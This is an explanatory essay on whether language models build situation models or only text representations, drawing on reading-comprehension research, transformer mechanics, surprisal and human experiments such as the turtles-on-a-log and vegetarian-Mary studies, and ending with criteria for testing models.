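# Do language models build situation models or only text representations? The tests and what they show

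## Situation models, textbases and how language models process text

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of the situation a text describes, including who is where, what has changed and what caused what. Psychologists distinguish it from the reader's memory of the text's words and the statements they make. They developed this distinction for people, and researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which learn by predicting how a text continues.

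Take a very short story:

*The wooden box on Anna's desk held a brass key and nothing else. Anna took the key out and put it in her pocket. She closed the box and went into the garden.*

Anyone who follows this knows that the box is now empty and the key is in the garden, although neither fact appears in the text.

### Three levels of representation

*Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), by the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch, distinguishes three levels at which a reader represents a text. The lowest is the surface form, the exact words and their order. Someone who kept only this could recite the text and would notice if "held" became "contained". According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually retain the wording of only the most recent clause.

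Next comes the textbase, the network of propositions that the text states. A proposition is a unit of meaning, roughly a predicate plus the things it applies to, and for the key story the main ones might run:

1. ON (box, desk)
2. HOLD (box, key)
3. HOLD-NOTHING-ELSE (box)
4. TAKE-OUT (Anna, key)
5. PUT-IN (Anna, key, pocket)
6. CLOSE (Anna, box)
7. GO-INTO (Anna, garden)

The textbase does not preserve the exact wording, so "contained only a brass key" would produce the same second and third lines. Propositions connect when they mention the same thing, as lines 2, 4 and 5 do with the key. The textbase also includes the few small inferences a reader needs to connect the sentences, such as that "she" is Anna and "it" is the key.

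The list doesn't include the fact that the box is empty. Line 2 remains because the text stated it and nothing in the list cancels it. The fact that the box is empty is part of the third level, the situation model, which van Dijk and Kintsch, as quoted by Gernsbacher, defined as the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. A reader builds it by combining the textbase with knowledge of the world, in this case that a thing taken out of a box is no longer in it and that a thing in someone's pocket moves with that person.

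A harder text shows more clearly how much a textbase can do without the third level. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson use two sentences from a lesson on the heart, which explain that blood flows down from the atria into the ventricles through openings called valves, and that the valves open in only one direction. A reader with only a correct textbase could repeat these sentences by rote and report that they are about valves. To draw correct conclusions about how the heart works, the reader also needs to know the layout of the chambers, either from memory or from earlier in the lesson. Kintsch and Rawson caution that the levels are names for kinds of information, and they do not claim that a reader stores each kind separately. This caution matters a good deal for machines.

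The third level, the situation model, was added later. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, described readers as producing a textbase and its gist. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, recall that until the early 1980s many cognitive psychologists, perhaps most, thought that comprehending a text meant building and retrieving a representation of the text itself. The newer view kept that representation, added one of the situation the text describes, and treated language as a set of instructions for constructing that situation.

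Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish situation models from schemata, which represent stereotyped situations. A restaurant schema includes waiters, menus and a bill in the usual order, while a situation model represents one particular lunch, on a given date, with a given companion. Readers use schemata to build situation models, but schemata cannot replace them, because general knowledge about boxes is not enough to work out whether Anna's box has anything in it.

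Researchers draw the boundary of the textbase in different places. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, applied the three levels to computer systems that answer questions about a passage. In their example, a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother sleeps, wanders off and reaches a forest. In their scheme, "Who climbed out of the castle?" needs only the surface level, and "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" needs the textbase. Only the question of what would have happened had the mother been awake needs the situation model. They place spatial, temporal and causal relations between sentences in the textbase, so some questions about Anna's key would also count as textbase questions by their definition. Van Dijk and Kintsch define the textbase more narrowly, and their definition is easier to apply. It includes what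 the text states and the minimum needed to hold it together, but not the resulting state of affairs.

### Mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird independently reached a similar position in *Mental Models*, also published in 1983. He used two levels where van Dijk and Kintsch used three. Johnson-Laird (1985) describes one representation that stays close to the linguistic form of the sentences and a deeper one that models the state of affairs. The first, which we can call the text representation, corresponds roughly to surface form and textbase together. It is the alternative to a situation model in every test of a machine.

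Johnson-Laird added the claim that the parts and relations of a mental model match those of the situation, whatever the structure of the sentences that described it. *The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) illustrates this with a visitor lost in the maze at Hampton Court Palace. At a familiar turning, the visitor may go left because they remember that the path on the right ends in a dead end, in which case they are using a model of the maze. They may also go left because they remember the advice to keep turning left, in which case they are using a verbal proposition. The behaviour is the same in both cases. If a new hedge blocked the left-hand path, a visitor with a model could work out another route, while a visitor following the advice would have only the rule.

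*What are mental models?*, an introduction by researchers who work on the theory, gives a smaller example. The expression onTop(ball, table) is a string of symbols, and inferring from it that the table is under the ball takes a further rule. A model with a ball above a table already represents both facts. Unlike pictures, mental models can include abstract markers, such as one for negation. Each model represents a single possibility, so if the story had put "a key or a coin" in the box, a reader would need two models to cover it. Models can be useful without being complete or fully accurate, and Johnson-Laird compares them with a clock, which serves as a model of the solar system.

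### How a clause joins the model

To explain how a reader gets from one sentence to the next, Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish the current model, which covers the clause the person is reading, from the integrated model, which covers everything before it. Updating means incorporating the current model into the integrated one. When the text ends, the complete model remains in long-term memory.

In their example, Peter takes the elevator to the fifth floor. The reader sets up a mental token for a male person called Peter, infers a building, and places the event in the past because of the tense. The next sentence is "He went to talk to his professor." The reader searches the integrated model for a male referent for "he" and finds only Peter. "Went to talk" supplies a goal. The tense has not shifted and no phrase marks a new time or place, so the reader places this event in the same stretch of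 time and region of space as the first. The reader also adds a token for the professor and probably infers that Peter is a student. Then the reader attaches the goal to Peter and links the second event to the first. Zwaan and Radvansky think that most of this happens in parallel.

The matching follows the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed in 1995. Each clause describes an event, and the reader indexes it on the five dimensions of time, space, cause, goal and protagonist. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, defines a match with the events still in the reader's working memory. A new event overlaps with them in time if it falls within the same time frame, in space if it happens in the same region, and in protagonist (which Zwaan later calls "entity") if it shares a person or object. It overlaps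 in cause if an earlier event helped bring it about, and in goal if both events belong to the same plan.

In the key story, "put it in her pocket" matches the earlier events on all five dimensions. The time, the place, Anna and the key are the same, taking the key out made it possible to pocket it, and both actions plausibly serve one purpose. "Went into the garden" breaks with the earlier events on space, and perhaps on cause. "The next morning a ferry left Naples" would match on none of the five. The account assumes that the dimensions count equally and that their effects add up, so each clause can be scored from zero to five by counting its matches. Clauses with higher scores should be easier to process, and their events should be more strongly linked to the others in memory. The evidence for both predictions comes from experiments on human readers.

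A reader compares each clause with only part of the story so far. To track time, the reader compares it with the most recent event. To track goals, the reader compares it with any goal still unmet, however far back the text introduced it. If the story had begun with Anna wanting to unlock the garden shed, a reader would keep that in mind while she closed the box.

Zwaan and Radvansky call weighting all the indexes equally a relatively simplistic assumption. They expect causes and goals to form the backbone of most stories, and readers to track location less reliably unless it matters to what happens. A tally of shared indexes also leaves out the order of two events and which of them caused the other. Zwaan recalls a reviewer who complained in 1999 that the events in the theory were "just empty nodes". The complaint applies to Anna's box too, because links between taking something out of the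 box and closing it do not represent the box as empty. Zwaan and Radvansky sketch an extended version that gives each person or object a token with properties attached, and "empty" could be a property of the box's token. But they expect readers to attach a property only when it matters for understanding the situation, so someone who understands the story well may never think about the inside of the box until asked.

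### How a transformer processes text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The system learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts the next word over and over across an enormous body of text, and its internal numbers are slightly corrected after errors. Later stages of training teach it to follow instructions, give the answers people prefer and solve problems in several steps. To write, the system picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

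The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each. The standard design for large language models is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original 2017 transformer), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The vector for "box" starts as a generic entry for the word and gains information about this particular box as it passes through the layers. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. A story of 40 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 1,280 hidden states, and anyone looking for a situation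 model inside the system has to search them.

Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token *i*, a layer computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* (a technical term, unconnected with Anna's) and a value *v*. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

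αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. When αᵢⱼ is large, token *i* takes much of its new information from token *j*. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel with different learned numbers, so they can track different things, such as pronouns. After the attention step, a small network processes each token's vector separately.

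Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. A model that works from left to right processes "it" before reaching the last word, so the hidden state at "it" may draw on both nouns.

Unlike a human reader, a transformer does not lose the wording of a story. As long as the story fits in the context window, which in current models can run to hundreds of thousands of words, attention can reach back to every earlier token. A model could therefore, in principle, wait to combine the facts until a question requires it. But attention only runs backwards, so nothing later in the story can change the hidden states at "held a brass key". This means the model cannot update, in Zwaan and Radvansky's sense, by going back to correct the old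 entry for the box. If it registers that the box is empty, it must do so in the hidden states of later tokens.

At the top of the stack, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Surprisal

Researchers often work with these probabilities in the form of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

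surprisal(word) = −ln p(word | preceding text)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The surprisal of "all" is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and that of "that" is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Surprisal is zero for a word with a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

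The surprisals of successive words add up. In the same illustration, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so its surprisal is about 0.26 and the two words together have a surprisal of 1.08. Researchers also add surprisals when a model splits one word into several tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) explains why this sum needs a small correction. In many models a token marks where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token "box" includes text that continues as "boxes" or "boxer". The correction is to count only continuations in which the word ends there.

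Studies also differ in the units they use. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, while *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) uses base 2 and reports bits. In bits, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 instead of 0.82. The choice of unit does not affect which of two words is more surprising.

The measure came into the study of reading through surprisal theory, which holds that unpredictable words take people more effort to process. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) credits the theory to Hale (2001) and Levy (2008). The measure's use in testing for situation models is more direct. Suppose the key story continues, "Anna's brother opened the box and found that it was", and the next word is "empty". A system that represents the box as empty should give that word a low surprisal. But a system that has only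 learned from many stories in which somebody opens a box and finds nothing might do the same, so a low value on one sentence is weak evidence of a situation model.

### The question for language models

Some theorists doubt that language models have anything beyond the text representation. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the human brain's language system produces only shallow meaning by itself, and that deep understanding requires sending information to other regions, which model minds, objects and places. Their clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding are early language models such as GPT-2, from 2019. They do not claim this of every later model, and they grant that nobody agrees on how much meaning the statistics of language can capture. *What are mental models?* goes further and rules out mental models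 in networks of any depth, because networks cannot represent negation or disjunction and nobody can scan them for new facts. The paper does not test this claim about format. A network's hidden states might well carry the information that a box does not contain a key, in a form that looks nothing like a diagram.

Others treat situation modelling as something that can be measured. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) defines it as the ability to form coherent representations of agents and events, and tests for it using the probabilities that models assign to an object's possible locations. On that approach, the question is the same for a small model from 2019 as for the strongest current systems. When a language model processes the story of Anna's key, do its hidden states represent the box as empty and the key as in the garden,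 in a way that shapes what it predicts next? Or do they represent only the words and the stated propositions, so that correct answers come from patterns in the text?

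## How experiments showed that human readers build situation models

To test whether readers build situation models, psychologists needed materials for which a situation model and a text representation lead to different behaviour. Asking whether Anna's box is empty would not separate the two, because a reader could answer from a model in which the box is already empty, or could remember that Anna took out the only thing in it and infer when asked that it is empty. Psychologists found several suitable materials, mostly by changing the situation a text describes while changing its words and propositions as little as possible.

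It was fairly easy to show that readers remember something other than the wording. In a 1967 experiment described in Langston's *Psychology of Language, Notes 8*, Sachs gave people a story about telescopes. When tested immediately after a sentence, people noticed changes in its wording as readily as changes in its meaning. After 80 more syllables, they still noticed changes in meaning but not in wording. This rules out a memory made only of surface form, but it doesn't show that readers go beyond the textbase, because a sentence with a new meaning also states a new proposition.

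### Turtles on a log

Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, found a way past the textbase a decade before anyone used the term "situation model". People listened to sentences and later took a recognition test, in which they said whether they had heard each test sentence before. Some of them heard this:

*Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them.*

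Others heard the same sentence with "beside" in place of "on". The test sentence replaced the final "them" with "it", so the fish now swam beneath the log. Both groups should have answered that this sentence was new. Zwaan and Radvansky report that people who had heard the "on" version often said they had heard the changed sentence before, an error known as a false alarm, while people who had heard the "beside" version rarely made this error.

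Memory for wording cannot explain the difference, because the change is the same single pronoun in both versions. The textbase cannot explain it either. The main propositions of the "on" version are:

1. REST-ON (turtles, log)
2. SWIM-BENEATH (fish, turtles)

The test sentence keeps line 1 the same and changes line 2 to SWIM-BENEATH (fish, log). In the "beside" version, line 1 is REST-BESIDE (turtles, log), and line 2 changes in the same way. Someone who had stored these propositions should notice the change equally often in both versions.

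The arrangement of the objects does differ. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath the turtles is also beneath the log, so "beneath them" and "beneath it" describe the same scene. A person who remembers the scene but not the words has no reason to reject the new sentence. If the turtles are beside the log, a fish beneath the turtles is not beneath the log. Changing "them" to "it" then changes the scene, and a person who remembers the original scene can tell that something is different. The evidence for a situation model is therefore that people confuse two sentences when both describe the same scene.

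Later attempts to repeat the experiment suggest that the effect depends on conditions. Jahn (2004) ran four experiments with the same kind of test. In the first, the effect appeared only when the text indicated that the spatial relation mattered causally. In the other three, a judgment task led people to consider whether the relations had consequences. They then built spatial models without being told to, and did so more reliably when the material was easier to take in. A Bulgarian replication by Rachev (2025) found no significant difference of the kind Bransford and colleagues reported, but a catalogue of replications lists its outcome as uninformative, so it is probably weak evidence. Jahn's more useful result suggests that people work out where the fish is relative to the log when they have some reason to care.

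### Three choices for one missing word

The turtle sentences distinguish a situation model from the two lower levels of representation combined. Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) tried to separate all three levels in a single task, and Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, consider the result strong evidence that all three exist.

In one of the test stories, George shows off his wealth by buying art. He owns a Persian rug, a French painting that cost $12,000, an Indian necklace that cost $13,500, a Ming vase and a Greek statue. The story never lists the five items in order of price, but a reader can work out the order, from the rug as the cheapest to the statue as the most expensive. In one sentence, George's wife is angry to learn that "the necklace cost more than the carpet", meaning the rug. After ten stories like this, people saw one sentence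 from each story without its last word and chose between two endings.

| Choice for the last word | Wording | Proposition | True in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpet or rug | different | same | both |
| carpet or painting | different | different | both |
| carpet or vase | different | different | only "carpet" |

People did better than chance on the first choice, better still on the second (the painting) and best on the third (the vase). Someone who remembered only the wording should do about equally well on all three. A textbase would help equally with the painting and the vase. The further improvement on the vase requires some record of the objects' relative prices. Familiarity with the words cannot explain it, since all four words appear in the story.

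The story also states that the vase and the statue are George's most expensive treasures, so anyone who remembered this could use it to reject "vase" during the test. The scores show that people could use the order of prices when they made their choice, but they are weaker evidence that anyone had put the five objects in order while reading.

### An object kept or left behind

Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, examined what readers have in mind partway through a story. They had also shown that the two turtle sentences change by the same amount at the level of propositions, and they matched their own texts in the same way. In the best-known text, John either puts on or takes off his sweatshirt before he goes jogging. The text then refers to John as "he" and never mentions the sweatshirt again. At some point the word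 "sweatshirt" appears, and the reader decides as fast as possible whether it was in the text.

Both versions mention the sweatshirt once, at the same distance from the test, and link it to John with a single verb. If readers had only a text representation, the sweatshirt should fade from memory equally in both versions. But in the situation described, the sweatshirt either goes with John or stays where he left it. Readers had the sweatshirt more readily available in memory when it had gone with him, and reading times agreed with the recognition test.

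The sweatshirt result could have other explanations. "Took off" may lead readers to assume the garment no longer matters, wherever they think it is, and they may find a man running in a sweatshirt in warm weather worth remembering. *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow, 1990) describes a design that depends less on the choice of verb. People memorised the layout of a building, then read about a character moving around in it. They answered questions about objects faster when the objects were near the character's current location. The distances came from the layout, not the sentences, although the name of a room may bring its contents to mind even if readers don't model where the character is standing.

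### Stories that contradict themselves

Another way to test what readers represent is to contradict it. O'Brien and Albrecht (1992) wrote stories such as one about Kim, who is standing either inside or outside a health club at the start. Several sentences later, she decides to go outside and stretch her legs. People took longer to read that sentence when Kim was already outside, which contradicts it. Word repetition should, if anything, have made the sentence faster to read in that version, because "outside" had already appeared.

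Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) did the same with traits. In their best-known story, cited by Richter and Singer (2017), a vegetarian named Mary orders a cheeseburger. The full version first describes her strict diet over several sentences. She then chats with a friend who has joined her for lunch, calls the waiter, studies the menu and orders. In a second version, the early sentences say that she loves junk food. The sentence in which she orders is identical in both versions, so its length and vocabulary cannot explain a difference in reading time. It also follows naturally from the sentences just before it, so a reader who connected each sentence only with its neighbours would notice nothing odd. Yet readers took longer to read it when Mary had been described as a vegetarian.

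Readers' slowing shows that they use information from well before the current sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they store this information as a situation. A reader might remember the proposition that Mary is a vegetarian, recall it when reading about food, and notice that it conflicts with general knowledge about cheeseburgers. Myers and O'Brien's 1998 resonance model explains retrieval in roughly this way, with words in the new sentence reactivating earlier material that overlaps with them. Frank and colleagues classify it as a textbase model because it contains only concepts and propositions from the text and connects them through shared elements.

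To test the two accounts against each other, O'Brien, Rizzella, Albrecht and Halleran (1998) added a qualification that resolves the contradiction. In one version, Mary is a vegetarian but does not keep to her diet when she eats out with friends. In another, she used to be a vegetarian but no longer is. Readers who had updated their model of Mary would have no reason to hesitate over the cheeseburger. But the old statement could still make them hesitate if it stayed in memory and came back whenever the text mentioned food. Readers did hesitate, although less than they did over the contradiction without a qualification.

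Zwaan and Madden disputed this in 2004, arguing that the stories contained confounds. After removing the confounds, they obtained results that fit what they call the here-and-now view, in which the current state of the situation guides comprehension and outdated facts don't interfere. The qualified stories pose the same problem as Anna's box, where the text never withdraws its statement about the key. Like plain contradictions, they show whether a reader still has access to an earlier fact, but they also show whether the reader knows that the fact no longer applies.

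Word association could also explain many findings of this kind, since some words lead people to expect others. Zwaan and Radvansky point to experiments by Hess, Foss and Carroll (1995), in which people read the last word of a sentence aloud. How quickly they read it depended on how well the word fitted the situation described so far, not just on its associations with earlier words.

### Why the timing of a test matters

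The turtle and art-treasure experiments both tested people after they had finished with the text, so the test itself could have prompted the inference. A person who hears that the fish swam "beneath it" may recall at that moment that the turtles were on the log, conclude that the log must have been above the fish, and accept the sentence. This would produce the same false alarm as a model built during listening. A late test can also lead researchers to underestimate what a reader built, because the reader may form a detailed model and forget parts of it before the test begins.

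Testing people during reading can address this problem, but it creates another. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, notes that an immediate test examines memory in the middle of comprehension, so it may pick up temporary activity that the reader doesn't retain. Reading times are also ambiguous. Slow reading usually indicates difficulty, but fast reading could mean that the reader either understood a pronoun easily or quickly gave up on it.

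McKoon and collaborators combined several measures because any one of them alone would have left the result open to another explanation. In one story, Sam takes up "deer hunting" and thinks that "they" are exciting to track. People read the sentence with "they" in 2,117 milliseconds on average when the story had been about outdoor sports in general, and in 1,785 when it had been about hunting. To check that readers had understood "they", the researchers then showed the word "deer" and asked whether it had appeared in the story. Responses took 948 milliseconds after the sentence with "they" and 1,070 after a sentence that did not refer to the deer. Delayed tests, with other stories in between, showed that people had also stored the link between "exciting" and the deer.

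Eye-tracking records reading continuously while the text stays on the screen. In *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025) recorded the eye movements of 82 Chilean adults and found that they looked longer at sentences in which the place or the character changed. Bailey and Zacks had found no significant slowdown at such changes in the original English versions of these stories, but their readers saw one sentence at a time and could not look back. Comparisons between sentences with and without a change have to allow for length, because those with a change averaged about 97 characters in the Chilean study and those without averaged 76.

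### How much readers infer

In 1992 Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff used the problem of timing to challenge much of the evidence for rich situation models. According to their minimalist hypothesis, readers without special goals or strategies routinely infer only what they need to connect neighbouring sentences and what follows from quickly and easily available information. McKoon and Ratcliff argued that most experiments that seemed to show further inferences had encouraged readers to make a special effort.

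Some of McKoon's own data suggest that readers may not even work out who a pronoun refers to. In another experiment in the 1991 report, Mary and John are washing dishes when Mary accidentally scratches John with a knife, "and then she dropped it on the counter". "She" can only refer to Mary, so if readers had singled her out, they should have recognised "Mary" faster than "John" at the end of the sentence. They took an average of 697 milliseconds for "Mary" and 695 for "John". McKoon warns against treating this as typical, since the two characters are almost interchangeable and most pronouns in real texts refer to someone who is already the centre of attention.

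Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, defended a constructionist theory whose central principle is a search after meaning. Readers try to build a representation that serves their purpose in reading, makes the text coherent both from sentence to sentence and as a whole, and explains why the text mentions what it does. The theory predicts that readers will look for causes and characters' goals, but will not usually infer what tools people used or what will happen next.

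The two theories make different predictions about Anna's story. Both predict that readers will work out that "she" is Anna. A constructionist would also expect them to wonder why Anna wants the key, and to connect it with a locked shed if the story had mentioned one much earlier. A minimalist would expect that connection only if the shed were still easy to recall, or if the next sentence made no sense without it. Neither theory clearly predicts that readers will think of the box as empty.

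The contradiction stories seem to favour the constructionists, because readers slowed down at a sentence that fitted its neighbours. But a minimalist can reply that several sentences about Mary's diet make the diet easy to recall. This makes the minimalist hypothesis hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance what counts as easily available. *Minimalism versus constructionism* makes a similar criticism, describing the hypothesis as a hedged and less testable version of an older theory. It also argues that connecting two neighbouring sentences often requires a model of the situation, so the line between minimal and constructive inference is in the wrong place. *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading* (Singer, Graesser and Trabasso, 1994) separately criticises the minimalist position.

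The contradiction experiments make it hard to believe that readers track only local connections. But they don't show that an ordinary reader keeps a complete, current record of every object in a story, and the constructionists never claimed that.

### Good-enough comprehension

Readers may also misunderstand what a sentence plainly states. Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues describe much of comprehension as "good enough", meaning that people often settle for an interpretation that suits the task even if it doesn't match the sentence. In an experiment by Christianson, Hollingworth, Halliwell and Ferreira (2001), people read sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". At first the deer seems to be what the man hunted, but it turns out to be the subject of "ran". Many people still answered yes when asked whether the man had hunted the deer.

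That could be a sensible guess about what a hunter was doing near a deer. The researchers therefore also used verbs such as "dress", which without an object mean that people dress themselves. After reading a sentence in which a woman dressed while the baby spat up on the bed, many readers reported that she had dressed the baby. They had revised the structure of the sentence enough to continue but had kept their first interpretation. In an earlier study, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two" although they knew that it was Noah.

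The representation readers build depends on their knowledge and on aids such as pictures. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment in which Glenberg and Langston (1992) gave people texts about four-step procedures whose middle two steps were to happen at the same time. The text had to describe one of those steps before the other. Readers who saw a picture of the two steps side by side linked both equally strongly to the first and last steps, as the procedure requires. Readers who saw a picture of them in sequence linked the steps in the order of the sentences. Readers of the same text therefore represented the procedure with one picture and the structure of the text with the other.

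Knowing the subject can matter more than reading skill. In a study by Schneider and Körkel (1989), third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that the younger children could use what they already knew to build a situation model of the match, whereas the older novices had to build one almost from scratch.

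### Human readers as a standard for machines

These results make it hard to use people as a standard for language models. If a language model fails to register that Anna's box is empty, it might have only a text representation, but many human readers might have missed this too. A fair comparison needs human scores on the same stories, from people with the same instructions and a similar reason to pay attention. Without those scores, researchers may hold a language model to a standard of complete and constant updating that no experiment has found in people.

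The human findings are also averages. A difference of a few dozen milliseconds across many readers and stories shows that situation models influence reading, but not that every reader built one for every story, or how detailed the models were. Graesser and Zwaan allow for situation models that range from sketchy to lifelike. A system that represented Anna and the key but not the inside of the box could fall within the human range.

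Some of the designs also depend on human forgetting. People confuse "beneath them" with "beneath it" because they remember the scene but forget the wording. A transformer with the original sentence still in its context window can compare the two pronouns directly and reject the changed version every time, whether the turtles are on the log or beside it. Perfect performance would then not show whether it represents where the fish is.

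## What would separate the two in a language model

Transformers have an almost perfect memory for wording, so they have no close counterpart to human forgetting. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested this memory with short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. They calculated the average surprisal of the second list as a percentage of the first list's. For GPT-2 and lists of ten unrelated nouns, this was 2% when the list was the same, 58% when the same nouns came back in a new order, and 96% when the nouns were new. GPT-2 could evidently retrieve both the words and their order, and lengthening the text between the lists to 435 tokens made little difference. A transformer with random weights showed no drop in surprisal, so the ability comes from training.

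An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses all its earlier input into a fixed-size state, behaved more like a person. It kept a rough gist that faded quickly and did not preserve the order of the nouns.

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared GPT-2 with 100 people who read passages that repeated without a break and were asked at intervals to guess the next word. On the first presentation of one passage, GPT-2's accuracy on each word correlated with people's at 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third, because people improved slowly while GPT-2 became almost perfect after a single presentation. The researchers traced this to attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current word and attend to what came after it. When they biased one middle layer towards recent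 words, GPT-2's predictions became more like people's.

A language model can use a strategy that human readers mostly can't. If asked where Anna's key is, it can look back at "put it in her pocket" and copy the last word. We can call a strategy text-only if it works from the wording, the stated propositions and the usual patterns of texts, without representing the state of affairs. But good recall of the wording is not evidence against a situation model, since a system could have both.

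### Situations as vectors

Frank and colleagues defined exactly what a representation of a situation could be for a tiny world in which two children, Bob and Jilly, play games. Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer (2019), in *Expectation-based Comprehension*, did the same for a world of three people on an evening out. The method starts from a large sample of possible states of the world. Each proposition gets a 1 for every state in which it is true and a 0 for every state in which it is false, and the resulting column of numbers is its situation vector.

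Here is an invented world for Anna's box with only eight sampled states. Identical rows stand for states that occur more often.

| State | Key in box | Key in pocket | Coin in box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a proposition *a*, which the researchers call its belief value, is the average of its vector over the *m* states:

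B(a) = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ(a)

"Box empty" has four 1s out of eight, so its belief value is 0.5. To get the vector for "*a* and *b*", we multiply the two vectors entry by entry, and to get "not *a*", we subtract each entry from 1. Conditional probability follows:

B(a | b) = B(a and b) / B(b)

"Key in pocket" is true in four states, and "box empty" is also true in three of them. Once we learn that the key is in Anna's pocket, the probability that the box is empty therefore rises to (3/8) / (4/8) = 0.75. The exception is state 7, where the key is in her pocket but the box holds a coin. The story says that the box held nothing else, so we can add "no coin in box". This leaves states 4, 5 and 6, in all of which the box is empty, and the probability becomes 1. The story never states that the box is empty, but we can infer it from the vectors for what the story does state, whereas a list of propositions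 would need a further rule to support the same inference.

Venhuizen and colleagues trained a small network to read sentences word by word and produce the matching situation vector. They calculated surprisal from the change in the vector at each word. In their training sentences, people who entered the cinema ordered popcorn and dinner equally often, so a measure based on word counts gave both words a surprisal of 1.61. But in the sampled states, popcorn is associated with the cinema. The network's surprisal was 0.34 for "popcorn" and 1.80 for "dinner", and "dinner" had the lower surprisal when the person entered a restaurant.

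Word frequency still affected the network's predictions. In this world people order water more often than champagne, but ordering champagne appeared nine times as often in the training sentences, and "champagne" was the less surprising word for the network. Even a system built to represent situations can therefore make predictions that follow the text statistics, so one such prediction from a language model would not prove that it lacks a situation model.

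These vectors define a situation representation but don't show that language models have one. The researchers constructed the worlds by hand and gave the networks the correct vectors during training, whereas a language model in pretraining gets only text. Each state in the evening-out world also covers a whole sequence of events, so the vectors can't show which of two places a person entered first, and the researchers allowed each person only one place. Frank and colleagues use a separate vector for each moment of the story, which suits a story in which a key moves from a box to a pocket.

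Their network also casts doubt on one reading of the art-treasure experiment, that people represent a text's wording and its situation separately. People in that experiment were least likely to confuse sentences that described different situations. The network produced the same pattern with a single vector, from a hidden layer of only six units. In its world Bob and Jilly always play soccer together, so "Bob play soccer" and "Jilly play soccer" are different propositions about the same situation. The hidden vectors were closest for sentences that differed only in wording, further apart for those that also differed in their propositions, and furthest apart for those that described different situations. A language model's hidden state might likewise carry the wording and the situation together.

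### Six criteria

Six properties are worth testing for, although a text-only strategy can imitate each of them to some extent.

| Property | Example | Text-only imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same state from different wordings | "She pocketed the key" and "the key ended up in her pocket" lead to the same answers | Matching synonyms and shared words |
| Different states from nearly identical wordings | "Took the key out" and "left the key in" lead to different answers | Associating "took out" with "empty" |
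| Unstated consequences | The box is empty | Completing a familiar kind of story |
| Updating after change | The key is no longer in the box | Naming the place the text mentioned last |
| Coherence across questions | Answers about the key and the box are compatible | Looking up each answer in a text that is itself consistent |
| Causal use | Altering the hidden states that encode "empty" alters the answers | An alteration that only makes the word "empty" more likely |

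Shared words are a serious problem when testing for the first property. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2019 language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another. It had relied on surface features such as the number of shared words, and its performance dropped sharply when those features no longer predicted the answer. A good test therefore uses paraphrases with few words in common and compares them with sentences that share most of their words but describe different states.

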